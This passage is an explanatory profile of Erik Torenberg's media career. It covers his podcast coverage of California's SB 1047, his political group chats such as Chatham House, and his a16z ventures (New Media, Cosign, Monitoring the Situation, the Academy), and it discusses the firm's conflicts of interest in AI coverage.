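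On 4 May 2024 The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* covered SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The guests were Nathan Calvin, who was working for the bill's passage, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed it, and Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur. Their two-hour discussion included the bill's threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training a model, whether AI needed a central regulator, what testing developers should do before release and how the law should protect whistleblowers. All three returned for *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that August, the month before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The choice of guests fits the promise in the podcast's launch post to present different opinions and follow them as they changed. Nothing indicates that Torenberg took part in either discussion.

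### Torenberg's own remarks on AI

Torenberg said little on the programme about his own views on AI. In the episode of 10 February 2023, he asked Labenz to respond to a criticism by the investor Peter Thiel, who had said that people working on AI had started out as idealists and then become frightened and passive, as part of a wider loss of faith in technology. Labenz answered that this did not fit OpenAI, which was moving fast. Torenberg replied that Altman might be an exception, but that Facebook and Google "had such a big head start, and yet what happened?" He seems to have found some truth in Thiel's criticism, though he may have been pressing the point as an interviewer without fully believing it.

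He was more direct about GPT-4 in late March. He said that he and a friend had wished for a researcher on call to look things up during their conversations, and that "now we don't need that person anymore". He called Labenz's plea to wait before building something much more powerful "a good note of caution", but he did not say whether he agreed, and he took no position on regulation. Torenberg helped to publish Labenz's worries about AI, but these remarks do not show that he shared them.

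### The group chats

Torenberg also ran private group chats while he was making podcasts. Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025) describes a network of chats among investors, founders, writers and political figures that grew quickly at the start of the pandemic in spring 2020. Sriram Krishnan, later a partner at a16z and then a White House adviser on AI, set up many of the technology groups. Torenberg independently started his own, using WhatsApp for technology and Signal for more political subjects. Both apps encrypt messages and can delete them automatically, which made members less afraid of leaks.

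Torenberg told Semafor that many people in 2020 felt there was a "monoculture" on social media. He said the chats gave people who disagreed with it a safe place to argue, and a way to "build consensus, feel that you're not alone". Andreessen, who belonged to several of Torenberg's groups, said on one of Torenberg's podcasts that people were talking in private because they could not say the same things in public. He said it would have been much better if they could.

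The chats and the podcasts drew on many of the same people. Torenberg named six guests for the first season of Upstream: Andreessen, the investors David Sacks, Balaji Srinivasan, Joe Lonsdale and Katherine Boyle, and the liberal journalist Ezra Klein. Semafor later reported that all of them except Klein were in at least one of the chats. Arguments could also move from a chat to a podcast, as a debate between the businessmen Mark Cuban and Vivek Ramaswamy did.

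### Chatham House

Torenberg started his best-known group, Chatham House, on Signal in the summer of 2024. He named it after the British think tank whose rule lets people repeat what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. By April 2025 it had about 300 members, including the economist Larry Summers, the historian Niall Ferguson, the conservative broadcaster Ben Shapiro and the Democratic analyst David Shor. Andreessen read it but seldom posted. Cuban, who supported the Democrats, was often at the centre of the arguments. In one week that April he debated affirmative action with Lonsdale and the work ethic with Shapiro, while Lonsdale and Srinivasan quarrelled over China.

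Torenberg told Semafor that he had wanted "a left-right exchange" because most group chats had become filter bubbles. Two conservative members saw the group as a way to bring centrists who were curious about Donald Trump over to the Republican side. Both accounts could be true, but the two members were describing a hope, and Semafor did not identify anyone who had changed sides because of the group.

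Semafor made a much larger claim about the chats as a whole, calling them the most important place where Silicon Valley's alliance with Trump took shape. This is hard to check because most of the messages had disappeared and the reporter, Ben Smith, had not been in the groups, though he interviewed about 20 participants. Some members also had reason to exaggerate their influence. Chatham House can explain little of the move to the right, which by Semafor's account was well under way by 2022, two years before the group existed. Andreessen credited Torenberg with "a valuable role in facilitating the vibe shift", but he was writing about the chats in general.

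The charge that such groups encourage conformity came partly from the writer Richard Hanania, a former member. In May 2022 Andreessen asked him to assemble a chat of "smart right-wing people", and Hanania included Torenberg. Hanania objected when members went along with Trump's false claims about the 2020 election, and felt that they did not want to hear his objections. He left in June 2023 and called the group a "vehicle for groupthink". A friend of Andreessen's told Semafor that it was Hanania's politics that had changed. Smith had similar doubts about private groups on the left. He had belonged to JournoList, an email group of mostly liberal journalists founded by Klein, and came to think such groups let members settle their differences in private and then present a united front in public.

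This criticism fits Hanania's chat better than Chatham House, where members disagreed openly and often. But that disagreement also drove some of them away. In mid-April 2025 Sacks, who was by then advising Trump on AI, complained that the group had become "worthless" because its loudest members were obsessed with hating Trump. He told Torenberg to start another "with just smart people". Tucker Carlson, the investor Shaun Maguire and the bitcoin billionaire Tyler Winklevoss then left.

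He also saw a business in the chats. He thought WhatsApp and Signal worked badly for groups of several hundred because they sent a notification for every message and had no proper member directory. According to TBPN Digest, he had been building a text version of Clubhouse, a live audio conversation app, in which some users could speak and others could only follow along. He dropped it when his plans changed around the time of his talks with a16z. He also invested in ChatBCC, a company that hoped to charge outsiders to read conversations among powerful people. The company would have difficulty doing this because many of those people had moved to private chats to keep outsiders from reading what they wrote.

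## Andreessen Horowitz: investing, media and a school, 2025 to 2026

On 21 April 2025 a16z announced that it was buying Turpentine and making Torenberg a general partner. He would invest in startups and help lead the firm's work on media and networks. Marc Andreessen said that he and Ben Horowitz had built the firm around media and contacts since it started in 2009, and had sometimes called it "a media company that monetizes via investing". Under that model, a podcast does not have to pay for itself if it helps the firm win good investments, whereas Turpentine's shows did.

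Andreessen had been talking to Torenberg nearly every day since 2019. Andreessen and Torenberg name nine companies in which a16z had invested alongside Torenberg, including the aerospace parts maker Hadrian, the satellite maker Apex and the software security company Socket. Andreessen praised Torenberg's "uncanny nose for talent and opportunity" and expected him to advise founders on hiring and finding their first customers. He also credited Torenberg's group chats with helping along the "vibe shift", Silicon Valley's turn away from progressive politics, and said Torenberg had opened his mind about how people can change.

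He wrote that Torenberg had "the results to show for" his decade of work. That is generous, given On Deck's contraction and Village Global's few exits. Torenberg had, however, reliably gotten to know promising people before they were well known, and a venture firm can use that skill even when the businesses built on it struggle.

The announcement gives no price for Turpentine. It also does not mention The Cognitive Revolution, which Labenz continued to host, so it is unclear whether a16z acquired any rights to the show.

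### How New Media works

At a16z Torenberg built a team called New Media, which makes and distributes media for the firm and the companies it backs. Its premise is that founders can now reach the public directly, without newspapers or television, but that most lack an audience and the skill to hold one. In June 2026 a16z described the team as "go-direct as a service".

Part of the service is production. Staff film videos and help founders write essays. Four weeks before World Labs released Marble, its AI tool for generating three-dimensional scenes, New Media proposed filming the announcement on a stage of LED screens, with Marble producing the scenery live. The team also made a documentary, held a launch event and introduced the company to influential people in visual effects. Outside agencies often want three to six months to plan a launch, according to Torenberg, Danco and colleagues (2025),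 in *What is New Media?*

The firm then publishes the results through its own channels. In June 2026 it claimed a million followers on X, 160,000 followers on Instagram, a quarter of a million subscribers to its daily newsletter and a million podcast downloads a month. Many people probably follow more than one of these channels. In November 2025 the podcast was appearing five times a week. If it kept that pace, a million downloads a month is about 46,000 an episode, or fewer if listeners were also downloading old episodes.

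Torenberg and colleagues defended daily publishing with a calculation. Someone who publishes weekly and improves by 1 percent each time, they wrote, will be about 65 percent better after a year, while someone who publishes every working day and improves by a fifth as much will be 165 percent better. The second figure is a mistake. With 50 weeks and 250 working days, the results are almost identical:

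1.01^50 ≈ 1.64 and 1.002^250 ≈ 1.65

Both publishers end up about 65 percent better. Publishing daily may still be wise because, as the team also argued, it makes the podcast a habit for listeners.

For a launch, a coordinator finds out what the founder wants and arranges the video, the essay, the social media posts and often conventional press coverage. Staff sometimes work inside the founder's company for a while. a16z says startups have gained tens of millions of dollars in contracts this way, but it doesn't name them. A launch also normally coincides with a new product, which would have won some customers anyway.

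The firm can afford to do this because it owns part of the companies. As an invented example, suppose that its funds own 10 percent of a startup worth $200 million and that a launch costs a16z $100,000. If the firm keeps a fifth of the funds' profit as carry, it receives 2 percent of any rise in the startup's value:

$100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5 million

The launch pays for itself if it makes the startup 2.5 percent more valuable. It may also help a16z win its next investment, since the firm tells founders about New Media when competing to back them.

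New Media also runs fellowships for people in newer jobs, such as "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside a customer's business. Members have dinners and group chats, and a16z has invited more than 90 people at a time to Carmel, California. The firm wants to help founders hire and members learn from one another. It also wants to know future founders well by the time they seek funding, which was Torenberg's purpose in starting On Deck.

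### David Booth and Cosign

Booth, who had run On Deck with Torenberg, joined a16z in October 2025 as a partner and head of ecosystem, which covers the firm's communities, events and contacts. *Joining a16z* (Booth, 2025) begins with preferential attachment, the tendency of people and money to go to whoever already has them. A startup with a famous investor finds it easier to hire, good staff attract customers, and customers attract more investment. Until a startup has had time to earn its own reputation, it benefits from the venture firm's.

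Like Village Global, a16z has to support a growing portfolio with a limited number of partners. Booth's solution was to connect founders with one another, so that a larger portfolio would make the firm more useful. Someone who joins a network of n people can form at most n new connections, so Booth overstated the gain when he wrote that every talented person who joins adds "another n^2" to the network's value. The total number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square. The 850 or so companies that a16z has backed form about 361,000 pairs, but most of those companies have no reason to talk to one another.

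a16z earns its money from investments and not from members' fees, so it has less reason than On Deck had to lower its standards to fill places.

The hiring product Cosign applies the same idea to individuals. Colleagues vouch for particular skills on a member's profile, and each endorsement, or "cosign", names the person who gave it. Members can also publish lists of people they would like to work with, vote for their favourites and look for jobs. Cosign's home page, *Believe in someone, first*, invites people to join and credits a16z as the maker. Booth had compared an early supporter to a relative who co-signs a young person's mortgage in his October post. The comparison is imperfect, because a co-signer must pay if the borrower defaults, while someone who endorses a weak candidate on Cosign loses only some credibility.

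In *Upside-down hiring*, published on 2 December, Wang and Torenberg (2026) advised founders to identify the two dozen best people they know, stay close to them and offer them a job as soon as they become available, even if no suitable post exists yet. A founder with few contacts would struggle to follow this advice without a service like Cosign or an investor willing to make introductions.

### Monitoring the Situation

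Torenberg's media work expanded into live news on 20 April 2026 with MTS, short for Monitoring the Situation, a round-the-clock stream on X. a16z had first used the name in autumn 2025 for a podcast that Torenberg hosted with Katherine Boyle, another general partner. Particle.news' *a16z Backs 'Monitoring the Situation,' a 24/7 Livestream News Venture on X* names Torenberg and Brent Liang, a colleague from New Media, as the venture's leaders. a16z funded it alongside several angel investors, including Packy McCormick, who had also invested in On Deck.

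The hosts react to posts on X as they appear, check the odds on prediction markets and bring on guests for quick comment. Andreessen presented MTS as a tool for "sense-making" in erratic times. The day after the launch, he discussed it with Torenberg and Theo Jaffee, a member of the founding team, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen* (2026).

Reviews were less favourable. Sceptics quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* saw MTS as venture investors switching between X, prediction markets and Wikipedia. A writer for the opinion site UnHerd noted that a host had read out Tim Cook's Wikipedia entry after Cook's exit from Apple, and thought MTS would struggle to stand out with so "little added interpretation or authority". Much of this follows from the format, because a small team cannot fill 168 hours a week with reporting or careful analysis.

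MTS was part of a wider move by technology companies into news. Earlier that April, OpenAI had bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business, for a reported price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Axios, the show now reports to Chris Lehane, Sam Altman's "top political operative". The Peak's *Silicon Valley is building its own media ecosystem* notes that TBPN had already become popular on X. a16z, by contrast, was still trying to build an audience for MTS.

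By November 2026 MTS was also producing longer interviews, mostly by Jaffee and Sofia Puccini. Some of its guests disagreed with each other. In May, Jaffee brought together the investor Balaji Srinivasan and the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who had quarrelled in public before, for *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media* (Jaffee, Srinivasan and Lorenz, 2026). They discussed whether people should rely on cryptographic proof or on journalism to establish the truth once AI can fake almost anything.

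### The Horowitz Andreessen Academy

On 22 September 2026 Torenberg announced the Academy, a full-time school in San Francisco for people who have just left high school or are in their first two years of college. a16z is putting $35 million into it, according to Slashdot's *Andreessen Horowitz Launches AI/Company-Building School As a College Alternative* (2026). The school will have no traditional grades, tests or homework.

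- Co-ops are work placements during the school year. A student can stay with one company or try several.
- Courses last from two days to four weeks, with company founders and senior staff as teachers. Subjects include selling, the history of computing and the engineering needed to run AI models.
- Pursuits are personal projects, which may be anything from a startup to three weeks of research abroad. They are meant to take up most of a student's free time.

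Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed up as founding partners, and more than 40 others said they would consider students for jobs. The launch post, *Introducing The Horowitz Andreessen Academy* (Biyani, 2026), says the partners will offer computing power, help write courses or provide placements, depending on the company. *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy* (Torenberg, 2026) says only that students "may have opportunities" to work at them.

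He argues for the school largely by defending college. He wrote that college students meet more people in four years than most adults meet in the next twenty, and learn whom they can rely on by doing hard work together. Talented teenagers who skip college to start companies miss this, because their friends are mostly online. On Deck had made a similar case to adults, but joining the Academy means giving up more, since an 18-year-old would miss at least a year of university.

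In December 2026 the school was taking applications for its founding class, a tuition-free, one-year program that will start in autumn 2027. CP24's *Tech elite's new school aims to replace university* (2026) calls the Academy a two-year school, which may describe the plan for later classes. Biyani pointed out that companies in a16z's portfolio had more than 19,000 open jobs. The firm could benefit even if few students start companies, because many of the others might work for businesses it partly owns.

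### The AI interviews and his own views

Torenberg hosts or co-hosts many episodes of The a16z Show, the firm's main podcast. He has a much larger role there than he had on The Cognitive Revolution. The show covers technology in general, but much of it is now about AI.

On 17 November 2025 Torenberg discussed alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, with Emmett Shear and Séb Krier. Shear had been OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days during the 2023 board dispute, and Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind. The title of a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025) reflects Shear's view that developers should aim for more than controlling AI. In January 2026 Torenberg and McCormick talked to the firm's founders in a16z's *Ben & Marc* (2026) about media and investing in the AI era. Later that year Torenberg and Horowitz interviewed Andy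 Jassy, the head of Amazon, about the company's $220 billion of spending on AI infrastructure.

In an episode released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman told Horowitz and Torenberg that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman also called for governments to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, so that people can still understand it and predict what will happen. He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. He was not very confident that it would go well for people, and said there would have to be "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Altman described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said he had found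 this conclusion hard to accept.

Torenberg's published statements about AI are mostly about what it lets people do. In the Academy announcement he wrote that the internet had made it possible to know anything and that "AI makes it possible to do anything", so that people are now "constrained only by our creativity". He thought the best school assignments would be problems too hard to solve without AI, or new problems that AI cannot yet solve. His claim about creativity is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, where he wrote that "networks and access matter" and offered students introductions, placements and a campus near the people who run the industry. He did not discuss the dangers that Labenz used to raise with him, or the limits that Altman would later propose on Torenberg's show.

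### Who the interviews are for

a16z has a financial interest in much of what these programmes cover. The firm's podcast has devoted an episode to Applied Intuition, and Torenberg has interviewed Amjad Masad, the head of Replit. He and a16z have both invested in each company. An interviewer in this position loses money if the guest comes across badly.

The firm also has political interests. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and declared American technological supremacy a political issue "on par with any other". In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a critical survey for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Johnston (2026) reports that a16z was spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy, had helped launch a $100 million super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend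 unlimited sums), and had pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Johnston also examined 18 of the firm's investments, including $1 million for Doublespeed, which runs thousands of fake social media accounts to make AI-generated advertising look like posts by real people. He chose the firm's "most notorious" investments, so they are not typical of its portfolio, but they show why a16z might gain from weak regulation.

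Torenberg's programmes also cover these policies. At a 2025 meeting for the firm's limited partners, who invest in its funds, he interviewed its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, about AI policy and their approach to Washington. The interview became a16z's *The Evolution of the Firm with Ben and Marc*. On MTS, Eddy Lazzarin, the technology chief of a16z's cryptocurrency arm, argued against pausing AI development, and Steven Sinofsky, a board partner at the firm, complained about the language of AI safety.

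a16z presents its stake in the companies as an advantage. Torenberg and colleagues wrote that the firm's incentives are "completely aligned" with those of the companies it backs, and the June 2026 account calls its business model one of the most "incentive-aligned" in the world for this work. For a founder, this is a good argument. An advertising agency gets its fee even if the launch fails, while a16z does well only if the company does.

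The same argument makes the problem worse for an ordinary listener. The founder wants customers, recruits and a higher share price, while the listener may want to know whether the product works or whether the government should restrict it. The June account is fairly clear about the team's intended audience. It largely endorses "insider media", in which people in an industry talk to one another and the public may listen in.

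The programmes do carry views that do not suit the firm. a16z's own podcast aired Altman's call for limits, and MTS interviewed Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligent AI. Listeners can learn a good deal from such guests about what influential people think, but a16z still chooses the guests and the questions.

Clear disclosure would help, as when Torenberg told Turpentine's listeners that he had invested in a sponsor. a16z links to a list of its investments at the bottom of its podcast pages, but the list omits companies that have not given the firm permission to name them. Listeners therefore cannot use it to rule out an a16z investment in a guest's company.
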